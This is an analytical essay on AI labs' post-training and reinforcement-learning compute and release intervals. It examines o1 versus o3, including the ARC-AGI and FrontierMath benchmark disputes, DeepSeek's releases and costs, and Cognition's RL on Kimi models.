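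Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute o1 had used, so Epoch AI's forecast used R1 as a proxy. Epoch AI also acknowledged that better data and algorithms might have produced most of the progress so far, in which case models could keep improving quickly after the growth in compute slowed.

Lambert shows a SemiAnalysis estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, divided their combined compute. The share used for post-training and RL rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while the share used for pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

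That does not mean that a typical model now gets eight times as much RL as pretraining. Patel's own breakdown for a leading developer is about 50% for research, 10% for training the models themselves and 40% for running models, mostly for customers. Both estimates come from the same firm, and they can both be true only if most of the 55% is research on post-training and RL rather than final training runs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports figures consistent with this. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

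The evidence for single models is patchy. Patel thought that RL for Mythos ran on less computing power than pretraining, which used under 200 megawatts. Asked whether RL had used more compute in total, Patel said only that the work was sequential and never needed more than about 200 megawatts at once. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), from the consultancy blog Digital Applied, gives a clearer but second-hand account of Cursor, which makes a coding tool. For its model Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold on the same base model and used more compute for RL than for pretraining that model.

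Other developers were far from that point. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that post-training used about 5% as much compute as pretraining for Alibaba's Qwen models, and probably less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it launched. They thought Google had used more compute to post-train Gemini 3, but still little compared with its rivals. Google's Pro line is also the only one whose releases did not speed up. This is consistent with heavy post-training shortening release intervals, but with only three large developers to compare, it could easily be a coincidence.

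The forecast ceiling seems to have held. If post-training and RL already take 55% of a company's compute, their share can grow by at most a factor of 1.8 before they take all of it. Total compute is growing at roughly the rate Epoch AI assumed. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Those figures cover all spending on compute rather than single training runs, so they are only loosely comparable with Epoch AI's "fourfold".

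Combining these growth rates with the SemiAnalysis shares suggests that spending on post-training and RL grew roughly seven to ten times a year between early 2024 and late 2026. Compute grew faster than spending because chips improved, but not by enough to reach a thousandfold a year, so the pace between o1 and o3 can't have lasted long. Exactly when it ended is unknown because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish RL compute for their models.

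OpenAI's median interval between releases fell from 113 days to 66 for the releases from December 2025 on, after the easy tenfold increases in RL compute had run out. If those increases had been the main reason for short intervals, the intervals should have lengthened again. Either the later rounds gained from something other than sharply rising RL compute, or OpenAI was willing to release models with smaller gains.

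### Short intervals without short projects

A developer can also shorten its release intervals without finishing any project faster. Suppose that every new model takes nine months, and that the developer has three teams, which start work in January, April and July. It releases their models in October, January and April. If each team starts a new project as soon as it finishes one, the developer keeps releasing a model every three months.

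In a steady state, the interval between releases equals the length of a project divided by the number of projects under way. If each project took nine months, OpenAI would need three or four under way at once to release models at its median interval of 77 days.

The largest developers have enough computing power to train several models at once, even new base models. Patel estimates that Anthropic, which has several gigawatts, used under 200 megawatts for the Mythos run. By that estimate, Anthropic had enough power to pretrain several such models at once, although it might have lacked the researchers or the ideas to make that worthwhile.

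Post-training makes overlapping work easier because several teams can start from copies of the same base model. One team can work on coding while another works on mathematics, and distillation can then combine the results, as in the recipes Lambert describes. But overlap also makes it harder to reuse one model's results in the next. In the example above, the April and July teams start before the January model exists, so they can't begin from its finished weights, and they get its best solutions late or not at all. A company that overlaps its work to release a model every three months may need most of a year to apply what it learned from any one model.

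### What slows a round of RL down

Post-training can itself take months. The biggest obstacle to making it faster is the time models take to generate long rollouts, since the trainer cannot use an attempt to update the model until that attempt has been scored.

The outside group that extended the smaller Olmo 3 Think model used 1,850 training steps. If each step had to wait for one rollout of median length, the waiting would total 9 days with Microsoft AI's maths and science problems, where the median rollout takes 7 minutes. It would total 119 days with its software engineering problems, where the median is 93 minutes. That is about twice as long as Patel's estimate for pretraining Mythos. More GPUs would let the model make more attempts at once, but would not remove the wait between steps.

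Developers avoid much of this waiting by letting the work overlap. Some GPUs generate rollouts while others update the weights, and the generating GPUs receive new weights in the middle of a rollout. The beginning of a rollout then comes from an older version of the model than the end. Training can still work with some difference between versions, but it goes wrong if the difference is too large. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) capped the difference at 16 steps in two of its own experiments with open models.

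Even so, a lot of hardware stood idle. One run used 192 GPUs to generate rollouts and 64 to train. It started more rollouts than it needed and discarded the slowest 60%, but the training GPUs still spent 30% of the time waiting. In a run with another model, GLM-5, the training GPUs waited 74% of the time because the tasks were too easy. The model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, so it learned nothing from them. The largest developers have better software than the open tools in these tests, but they also train on longer tasks.

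The GLM-5 result also shows why tasks run short. A developer can reuse a practice website for years, but an exercise on it stops being useful once the model always succeeds. The developer then has to find harder exercises, and few existing materials will do, whereas pretraining could start with text already on the internet. Kourabi and Patel describe one project that began with 450,000 proposed changes to public software and yielded 21,336 usable training tasks, under 5% of the total. 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of a SemiAnalysis discussion, reports prices of more than $10,000 for a single good software engineering task and expects the leading developers to spend over $10 billion on data in 2026.

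Experiments also use a lot of compute, which the compute arithmetic leaves out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on compute for research and development with what they spent on the final training runs of their released models. The final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At OpenAI's ratio, a model that takes 101 units to train comes with about 950 units of other research. A final RL run may use only 1 unit and still depend on a great many trials of problems, graders and settings. Epoch AI similarly argues that GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its development as a whole probably used more.

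A smaller update doesn't need less safety testing, and monitoring a model during training takes additional compute. According to Lambert, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models. A finished model may also have to wait for release. Patel claimed in August 2026 that the best existing model had been trained in February and was still unreleased.

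Lambert, who has spent years building open models, said in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier was "rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements". He compared it with pretraining at the beginning of 2023, and thinks the problem is solvable with enough money and commitment. Smaller organisations can still run a modest round, as Ai2's quick update of Olmo 3 Think showed.

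## The case of o1 and o3

OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1 and o3, became the standard example of how quickly a second round of reasoning RL can follow the first. The gap between them was usually given as three months, though other ways of counting give four or seven. The o3 that set records in December 2024 was also a different model from the one customers got in April 2025.

### The dates

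OpenAI (2024) announced o1-preview on 12 September and gave paying ChatGPT users access the same day. It also published test scores for "the next update, currently in development", which became the full o1. OpenAI released that model on 5 December, the date on the company's post in TechRadar's *12 Days of OpenAI* (2024). The launch opened a series of twelve announcements, and o3 closed the series on 20 December. (OpenAI skipped the name "o2" over trademark concerns.)

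Customers could not use o3 yet. OpenAI showed o3's test scores in a livestream and invited safety researchers to try it first. Applications closed on 10 January (OpenAI, *Early access for safety testing*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to launch a smaller model, o3-mini, around the end of January and the full o3 "shortly after that" (Willison, 2024, *Live blog*). OpenAI released o3 on 16 April (OpenAI, 2025).

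| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview announced, 12 Sep 2024 | o3 announced, 20 Dec 2024 | 99 |
| Full o1 released, 5 Dec 2024 | o3 released, 16 Apr 2025 | 132 |
| o1-preview released, 12 Sep 2024 | o3 released, 16 Apr 2025 | 216 |

*OpenAI's o3* (2024), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, counts three months between OpenAI's announcement of the first version of o1 and its announcement of o3. Epoch AI's figure of four months is closer to the time between releases. It dates o1 to 17 December, when developers got access, which makes the interval 120 days. Someone who started using o1-preview on its first day waited seven months for o3.

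On 17 December, OpenAI gave developers a slightly different version of o1 from the one ChatGPT users had received 12 days earlier. OpenAI (2024) called it "a new post-trained version" of the same model. It scored 79.2% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, up from the 74.4% OpenAI had published for o1 in September. That gain is hard to interpret, because OpenAI's published score for o1-preview fell from 44.6% to 42.0% over the same period. The extra training may also have taken longer than 12 days, since OpenAI may have started it before launching the earlier version.

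### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI described o3 as the result of continuing to scale up reinforcement learning. In its April announcement, the company said it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude (a factor of ten) and still saw clear gains.

A chart from the April livestream, which plots accuracy on AIME against compute, also shows the tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to the final o3. The presenters did not explain whether the compute axis covered all training or only the RL stage.

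Epoch AI thinks the chart's compute axis almost certainly covers RL alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, yet it solved around 25% of the problems on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. If the axis included pretraining, that version would have had hardly any, and a model that had barely learned to predict text would be unlikely to score that well. OpenAI would also have had to make many versions of o1 by stopping pretraining at different points, which would have been strange.

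GPT-4o's score supports this reading. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, which had a full pretraining run but no reasoning RL, solved only 9.3% of AIME problems in a single try. A model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute could hardly have done almost three times as well as GPT-4o.

If the axis does show RL alone, o3's total training compute was much less than ten times o1's. The two models probably shared a base model. In December, Interconnects guessed from o3's running costs that OpenAI had given it a larger base model, but in a later talk, *Crafting a good (reasoning) model* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert relayed Dylan Patel's claim that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share one. That claim fits the log-perplexities OpenAI published in 2026.

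OpenAI also increased the compute used to answer questions, so o3's higher scores come partly from longer reasoning. OpenAI said that o3 still outperformed o1 in ChatGPT at equal cost and speed. If so, the training itself also helped, but OpenAI did not say how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer reasoning.

### How much better o3 was

The figures below mix results from OpenAI, Epoch AI and ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests.

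| Test | o1-preview | o1 | o3 as announced | o3 as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 83.3% | 96.7% | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.3% | 48.9% | 71.7% | 69.1% (OpenAI), 62% (Epoch AI) |
| FrontierMath | about 2% for the best earlier model | | about 25% | about 10% (Epoch AI), 15.8% (OpenAI) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 13% | 25% to 32% | 75.7% or 87.5% | 41% or 53% |

The AIME figures come from the chart in OpenAI's December livestream. The two o1 figures match the results OpenAI published in September for the most common answer among 64 attempts, rather than for a single attempt, and OpenAI presumably measured o3 the same way. The full o1 scored 74.4% with a single attempt, so comparing that score with o3's 96.7% makes the improvement look about nine points larger.

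Epoch AI ran its own mock version of the competition. Its *o1-preview* gives a score of 31% for o1-preview, and its *o3* gives 73% for o1 and 84% for the released o3. Scores rose more between the two versions of o1 than between o1 and o3. o3 had less room to improve, but the share of wrong answers also fell more in the earlier step, by about 60% compared with 40%. OpenAI had published scores for both versions of o1 on the same day in September, so by then it had already made much of the progress that customers saw that autumn.

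SWE-bench Verified tests practical programming. The model gets a real software project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a fix. The larger gain on this test was from o1 to o3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 69.1% for the released o3, a little below the 71.7% announced in December. OpenAI leaves out 23 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its systems. Counting all 23 as failures would lower o3's score to about 66%, still above the 62% Epoch AI measured. Differences in the software around the model might explain the remaining gap.

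o3 also improved on broader measures. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, and their 90% uncertainty ranges do not overlap. That is a gain of 4.4 points in 120 days, or about 13 points a year. METR's time horizon rose from 39 minutes to about two hours. Outside experts whom OpenAI asked to judge difficult real-world tasks found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's, a useful improvement but a much less dramatic one than the mathematics scores suggest.

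### The ARC-AGI record and the model OpenAI released

The result that attracted most attention in December was o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, a test made up of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5% and o1 at its highest setting 32%. On 100 unpublished puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% in one configuration and 87.5% in another.

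The two scores, 12 points apart, came from the same weights, so the gain required no further training. OpenAI had o3 try each puzzle 6 times for the lower score and 1,024 times for the higher one, which took about 172 times the compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates the cost at $26 per puzzle with 6 attempts and $4,560 with 1,024. Paying a person to solve one would cost about $5.

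Even in the cheaper configuration, o3 had an advantage because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for practice. The test puzzles were different, but the training had exposed o3 to their format. ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training.

François Chollet, who created the test, speculated that o3 searched through possible lines of reasoning with a second model judging them. If OpenAI had needed to invent such a system, o3 would be weak evidence of how quickly a developer can repeat an existing kind of training. Interconnects disagreed, arguing that a model announced only three months after o1 was most likely the same method scaled up, and that OpenAI could get these scores by having it answer many times and taking the most common answer. ARC Prize's token counts fit that simpler explanation. They work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt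 in both configurations, so the extra compute went into more attempts of the same length. o3 may still have used a second model as a judge, but the token counts can be explained without one.

In April, OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it had released was a different model from the one in the December test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several changes. The released model could take in images, had less compute available when answering, and had extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, although its training data probably included some of the public puzzles.

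The released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize excluded the result because the puzzles it answered first tended to be the easier ones. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it scored under 3% at both low and medium.

This was still a large improvement on o1, which had scored 25% at low and 31% at medium. The gain at medium is 22 points, compared with 44 between o1 at its highest setting and o3's cheaper run in December. The 22-point figure is rough, because settings with the same name may not use equal compute, but it is a much better guide to what customers gained. The December score shows what OpenAI could get from a research model with a generous budget.

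### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a collection of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, caused a similar dispute. Epoch AI introduced it only weeks before OpenAI announced o3, when the best models solved about 2% of the problems. OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3, but when Epoch AI tested the released model in April, it scored about 10%.

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, described the gap as the model performing worse than OpenAI had originally stated. That is true of the headline figure, but according to a report carried by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, used more compute at answer time, or tested it on a different set of problems. Epoch AI had used 290 problems, while the version of the set available in December had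 180. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 15.8% for the released o3 with access to Python.

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was a separate problem, and in January Fortune (2025) described "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was setting aside. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it.

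OpenAI's access to the solutions makes the December figure weak evidence on its own, though it does not prove that OpenAI trained on them. The drop from 25% to 10% has ordinary explanations, and o3's later scores are still five to eight times the previous best. Those scores can't be compared directly with scores on the current version of the test, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

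### Whether three months was the right figure

o3 arrived after a series of reports that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than before. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, argued that it was hard to look at o1 and then at o3 some three months later and say that progress was slowing. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told the newsletter that he had expected o3's FrontierMath performance to take more than a year. The optimistic conclusion was that reasoning RL had started a new paradigm, in which a developer could make in three months the kind of advance that used to require a year or more and a new base model.

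Sceptics objected that OpenAI had made progress look faster by announcing o1 late and o3 early. Rumours of an OpenAI reasoning project, known as Q* and Strawberry, dated back to November 2023, so a working prototype of o1 had probably existed for about a year by the time OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI had waited to announce o1 until customers could use a version of it, but announced o3 while it was still far too expensive to sell.

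The long history before o1 is the weaker part of this objection. Inventing a method takes time, but a developer only has to do it once, so the first reasoning model should be slow to develop even if later rounds of reasoning RL are quick. OpenAI's work in 2023 counts against the three-month figure only if it was also work on o3.

The full o1 and o3 differed in readiness when OpenAI published their scores, but less than it first appears. OpenAI published the full o1's scores in September, 84 days before it released the model, and o3's scores 117 days before release. Customers could not yet use either model when its scores were published, so the 99 days between the two sets of scores is a fair measure of the time between the models. o3 then took 33 days longer than o1 to reach customers, so the two releases were 132 days apart.

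The release dates of o1 and o3 do not show how long the work took. They would be consistent with OpenAI finishing o1's training in June 2024, starting on o3 immediately and finishing it in December, in which case o3 would have taken six months. OpenAI has not said when o3's training began. The tenfold increase in RL compute does not show how long training took either, because OpenAI could have used more GPUs, trained for longer, or both.

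The comparison with pretraining is also lopsided because it compares the shortest available interval for o3 with the gap between whole GPT generations. An interval of 132 days is 30% to 44% shorter than the intervals before GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which is a smaller reduction than a change from yearly to quarterly releases.

The model's improvement in that time is more notable. OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 2% with GPT-4 to 5% with GPT-4o over 14 months. The released versions of o1 and o3, four months apart, scored 31% and 53% at the medium setting. ARC-AGI suits reasoning models unusually well, so the contrast would be smaller on most other work. OpenAI's testers had not preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks. But the gain in coding and the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index make it unlikely that o3 was mainly a repackaging of o1. The optimists were right that a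 second round of reasoning RL could produce a substantially better model soon after the first, but they had much less evidence that OpenAI could make one from start to finish in three months.

OpenAI reported that its next flagship, GPT-5, scored 26.3% on FrontierMath, about the same as the score it had announced for o3 in December 2024. It later removed o3 from ChatGPT, according to a note on the original launch page (OpenAI, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Fortune (2026).

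## What published training reports show

The best evidence on the cost and speed of post-training comes from developers that publish their methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its models' weights along with technical papers. Between December 2024 and December 2025, it released eight models that all derive from a single pretraining run.

### Eight releases from one pretraining run

The dates below come from the release list of DeepSeek (2026). "Continued" means that DeepSeek resumed pretraining from its existing base model.

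| Release | Date | Days since previous | Base model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | | New | Fine-tuning, some RL, distillation from an R1-series model |
| R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 25 | Unchanged | Large-scale reasoning RL |
| V3-0324 | 25 Mar 2025 | 64 | Unchanged | Updated |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 64 | Unchanged | More RL |
| V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | 85 | Continued, for longer inputs | One model with and without reasoning; tool use |
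| V3.1-Terminus | 22 Sep 2025 | 32 | Unchanged | Minor update |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 Sep 2025 | 7 | Continued, for cheaper long inputs | Repeated on the altered base |
| V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 63 | As for V3.2-Exp | RL on a larger scale |
| V4 (preview) | 24 Apr 2026 | 144 | New | Specialists merged by distillation |

The median interval between the first eight releases was 63 days, compared with 77 for OpenAI and 74 for Anthropic. The next new base model came after 144 days, the longest interval in the series. This is the pattern we would expect if post-training makes short intervals possible, but it comes from only one company and one new base model.

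At least two of the intervals are much shorter than the development work behind the releases. R1 came 25 days after V3, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distilling reasoning from an R1-series model into V3, so DeepSeek must have had such a model before it released V3. It had also shown a preview, R1-Lite, in November. V3.2-Exp came a week after V3.1-Terminus, but 52nlp's bilingual copy of DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp技术报告英中对照版* (2025), says it was built from a Terminus base checkpoint with further pretraining and then post-training. DeepSeek almost certainly started on V3.2-Exp before Terminus came out.

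DeepSeek also modified the V3 base model without replacing it. For V3.1, it trained the base on long texts in two more phases, according to the model tracker aiviewer. For V3.2, it changed the attention mechanism, the part of a model that draws information from earlier tokens. It added a small component, the indexer, that selects which earlier tokens matter, so the attention mechanism no longer has to process all of them.

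*Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a set of notes on the paper, describes how DeepSeek added the indexer to a model it had already trained. DeepSeek froze the model and trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps, then trained all the weights together. An outside comparison table, *DeepSeek V4*, puts this continued pretraining at 943.7 billion tokens, about 6% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3. A developer can therefore make a fairly deep change to an old base model with a small fraction of the original training, so the question of whether two releases "share a base" doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer.

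### How much the models improved

The gains were uneven. On the 2025 AIME, R1-0528 scored 87.5% and V3.1 in its reasoning mode scored 88.4%, according to vpssos' *DeepSeek-V3.1 Released*. The AIME has 30 problems across its two papers, so that gain is about a quarter of one problem. V3.1 scored slightly lower than R1-0528 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

V3.1 got those scores, which were similar to R1-0528's, with 20% to 50% fewer tokens. When it could search the web, it scored 29.8% on a hard general-knowledge exam, against 24.8% for R1-0528. DeepSeek advertised V3.1 mainly for tool use and tasks with many steps, and it was better than R1-0528 at those. Customers who used it for competition mathematics got similar results for less money.

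V3.2 raised the AIME score to 93.1% in December, cutting the share of wrong answers from 12.5% to 6.9% in about six months with no new pretraining run. DeepSeek's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also rose during this period. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives that model 144, compared with 141 for V3.1, released 39 days earlier, though this difference is small given the index's wide margins of error. DeepSeek had designed V3.2-Exp to run more cheaply rather than to be more capable.

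### Why the cost figures differ so much

DeepSeek's figures for V3 suggest that post-training took very little computing time. Pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or about 2.66 million for all 14.8 trillion, on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, which implies about 2,000 GPUs running for 55 days. Training on longer inputs took another 119,000 GPU-hours. Post-training took 5,000, which the same cluster could complete in about two and a half hours.

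Epoch AI estimates that R1's RL alone took about 6 × 10^23 operations, or 20% of the compute used for V3's pretraining. That share is a hundred times what DeepSeek reports for V3's post-training. The estimate assumes that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token. By the usual rules of thumb, generating a token takes 2 operations per weight and training on it takes 6, so the total is 2 trillion × 37 billion × 8, or 5.9 × 10^23. At rental prices this would cost about $1 million, compared with about $6 million for training V3.

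The V3 figure is so low mainly because V3 learned its reasoning from worked solutions supplied by an R1-series model. That model had already gone through the compute-intensive trial and error. V3's 5,000 GPU-hours can't have covered much of that work, which DeepSeek counted under a different project.

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. That 10% is a minimum for all post-training, while the 20% for R1 is an outside estimate for RL alone, so the two figures don't show that RL's share fell. If "pretraining cost" means V3's 2.66 million GPU-hours, post-training for V3.2 took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, more than fifty times as much as for V3. That would take more than five days on V3's cluster.

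Two models from American companies had much smaller RL stages than R1. Nvidia made Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had pretrained. Its RL stage took 140,000 H100-hours, which Epoch AI converts to around 10^23 operations, less than 1% of Llama's pretraining. The RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute as the model's pretraining. It ran for only 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem, for a total of 46,080 attempts. Epoch AI assumes an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives about 460 million tokens. R1 generated roughly four thousand times as many.

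| Model | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | All post-training | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| R1 | RL | about 6 × 10^23 operations | about 20% |
| V3.2 | All post-training | at least 266,000 GPU-hours, if measured against V3 | over 10% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | RL | 140,000 GPU-hours, around 10^23 operations | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | RL | under 10^20 operations | under 0.01% |

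Both models scored well, and Ultra was comparable to R1 and o1. But before RL, Nvidia had trained Ultra on worked solutions from R1, and Microsoft had trained Phi-4-reasoning on worked solutions from o3-mini. The models' small RL stages show how little RL a developer needs to catch up once a good reasoning model exists, but they are poor evidence of how much it takes to build the first one.

The percentages can also be misleading because they depend on the size of the base model. Ultra's RL took between a sixth and a quarter as much compute as R1's, but as a share of pretraining compute it was at most a fiftieth of R1's. Most of that difference arises because Llama 3.1 405B took about 13 times as much compute to pretrain as V3. The absolute figure is more useful for judging whether a developer has enough compute for another round of RL.

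None of these numbers includes failed attempts. Ai2 took about nine days for all post-training of its larger Olmo 3 model. *Olmo 3* explains that the team ran each stage several times with different settings because there is too little theory to predict which will work for a given base model. Testing the checkpoints also took a noticeable share of the compute because reasoning models write long answers. Pretraining still used most of the GPU-hours.

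### Building one model from many specialists

With V4, DeepSeek returned to pretraining from scratch. It trained two new base models, V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion, each more than twice V3's total. It also changed how it produces the final model after pretraining, which could shorten later rounds.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. DeepSeek fine-tunes the base model on good examples from that field and then applies reinforcement learning. It then trains a single student model to imitate more than ten of these specialists.

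The student writes its own attempt at a task. At each token, the training program compares the student's probabilities for what comes next with those of the specialists, and shifts the student's weights to reduce the difference. The paper calls this on-policy distillation, because the student learns from text it wrote itself rather than from text the specialists wrote. For a set of specialists, the quantity that training reduces is

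w₁ · D(student ‖ specialist 1) + w₂ · D(student ‖ specialist 2) + …,

where each w is the weight DeepSeek gives to a specialist and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

Suppose the student is halfway through an equation and gives "add" and "subtract" a probability of 0.5 each, while the mathematics specialist gives "add" 0.1 and "subtract" 0.9. The divergence at that token is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04. Distillation gives the model a correction like this at every token, whereas RL gives it one score for a whole attempt, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

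For V3.2, DeepSeek had also trained specialists, but it finished with a single RL stage that mixed reasoning, tool use and general behaviour. If the coding team finds a fault in its problems during a mixed run, every team may have to start again. Slow software tasks can also hold up quick mathematics problems.

With separate specialists, each team can choose its own settings and restart its own run. For example, if four teams each needed three weeks of RL, followed by one shared week of distillation, the work would take thirteen weeks in sequence and four in parallel. Both schedules use the same total compute, so the parallel one needs about four times as many GPUs during the first three weeks. The developer could later improve only the coding specialist and repeat the distillation, although DeepSeek has not disclosed whether it does this.

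DeepSeek also built software that lets a more urgent job interrupt RL at any moment. The software records each token as the model generates it, so an interrupted rollout can resume where it stopped. Restarting interrupted rollouts from the beginning would be simpler, but the model would gradually learn to write shorter answers, because those are more likely to finish before an interruption.

In the paper, DeepSeek credits these systems with "substantially accelerating the iteration cycle for model releases". This supports the idea that better post-training shortens release intervals unusually directly, but DeepSeek gives no before-and-after times. Other developers have adopted similar methods. For its Kimi K3 model, Moonshot, another Chinese company, trained a specialist for each combination of field and reasoning effort and merged them in the same way, according to Cognition's *Introducing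 SWE-2* (2026).

Specialists still need a good base model. DeepSeek compared its base models under identical settings. On FACTS Parametric, a test of factual knowledge, V3.2's base scored 27.1% and V4-Pro's scored 62.6%. The score on the MATH benchmark rose only from 60.5% to 64.5%, and on one coding test it fell from 63.9% to 59.2%. The new pretraining run therefore added much more knowledge than mathematical skill, which DeepSeek had already been improving through RL.

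Pretraining had become more efficient too. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights a model uses per token multiplied by the number of tokens. By that measure, V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, while V4-Flash took about a quarter less. V4-Flash's base model still beat V3.2's on most of the tests. Developers may be releasing models faster partly because a better base model now takes less compute to train.

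### What happened after V4

DeepSeek released its V4 models as previews in April 2026. On 31 July, it replaced the V4-Flash preview with an official version. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) claims that this smaller model scored far above the V4-Pro preview on tasks that involve using tools. The official V4-Pro followed on 13 August, 111 days after its preview, so even if DeepSeek's new systems sped up post-training, it still didn't finish its largest model quickly.

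V4.1-Flash came out four weeks later. DeepSeek (2026) describes a new architecture with 552 billion weights, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, along with new pretraining methods and larger-scale RL. It must therefore have been a new base model, although it was numbered like a point release. DeepSeek considered it so much better value than V4-Pro that it sent all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, only a month after V4-Pro's official release.

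The 17 October update looks like another round of post-training. According to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布*, DeepSeek used RL in which the model gave feedback on its own work, and this made it better at building complete software projects from very short requests. It also finished tasks faster and wrote less. The update came 37 days after V4.1-Flash, which came 139 days after the V4 preview. New base models still take longer to arrive, but 139 days is far less than the 484 between V3 and V4. Post-training can't explain that shorter interval, because both V4 and V4.1-Flash needed new pretraining.

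### Building on another company's model

Cognition, the American company behind the coding agent Devin, can release flagship models without doing any pretraining itself. It downloads another developer's model weights and applies its own RL. It released SWE-1.7 on 8 July 2026, SWE-2 on 10 September and SWE-2.1 on 24 November, at intervals of 64 and 75 days. OpenAI and Anthropic release models at about the same rate.

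*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's RL raised the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 from 30.1% to 42.3% on FrontierCode, a programming test that Cognition designed. Because Moonshot had already given K2.7 extensive RL, the team argues that post-training shows no sign yet of a ceiling.

But Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, scored 44.2% on the same test before Cognition trained it, eliminating the lead Cognition had gained from months of work. Cognition switched to K3, and its RL raised the score to 50.0%. On other coding tests, the gain over K3 was about 5 points.

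Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) describes a second model trained from K3, again with RL alone, and this time the gains were much larger.

| Test | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1% | 41.3% | 19.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2% | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| ProgramBench | 17.0% | 44.0% | 31.5% |
| SWE Marathon | 32.5% | 54.9% | 38.8% |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7% | 71.0% | 70.2% |

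Kimi K3.1 is Moonshot's own update. SWE-2.1 beats it on four of the five tests, with the widest margin on Cognition's own test, and loses clearly on Terminal-Bench. These are all coding tests, and Cognition ran the comparison, so the results don't show that SWE-2.1 is better in general. The comparison with SWE-2 is more useful here, because Cognition roughly doubled its scores on several hard tests in 75 days without a new starting model. This case doesn't fit a simple pattern of diminishing returns, in which each round of RL on the same model adds less than the one before.

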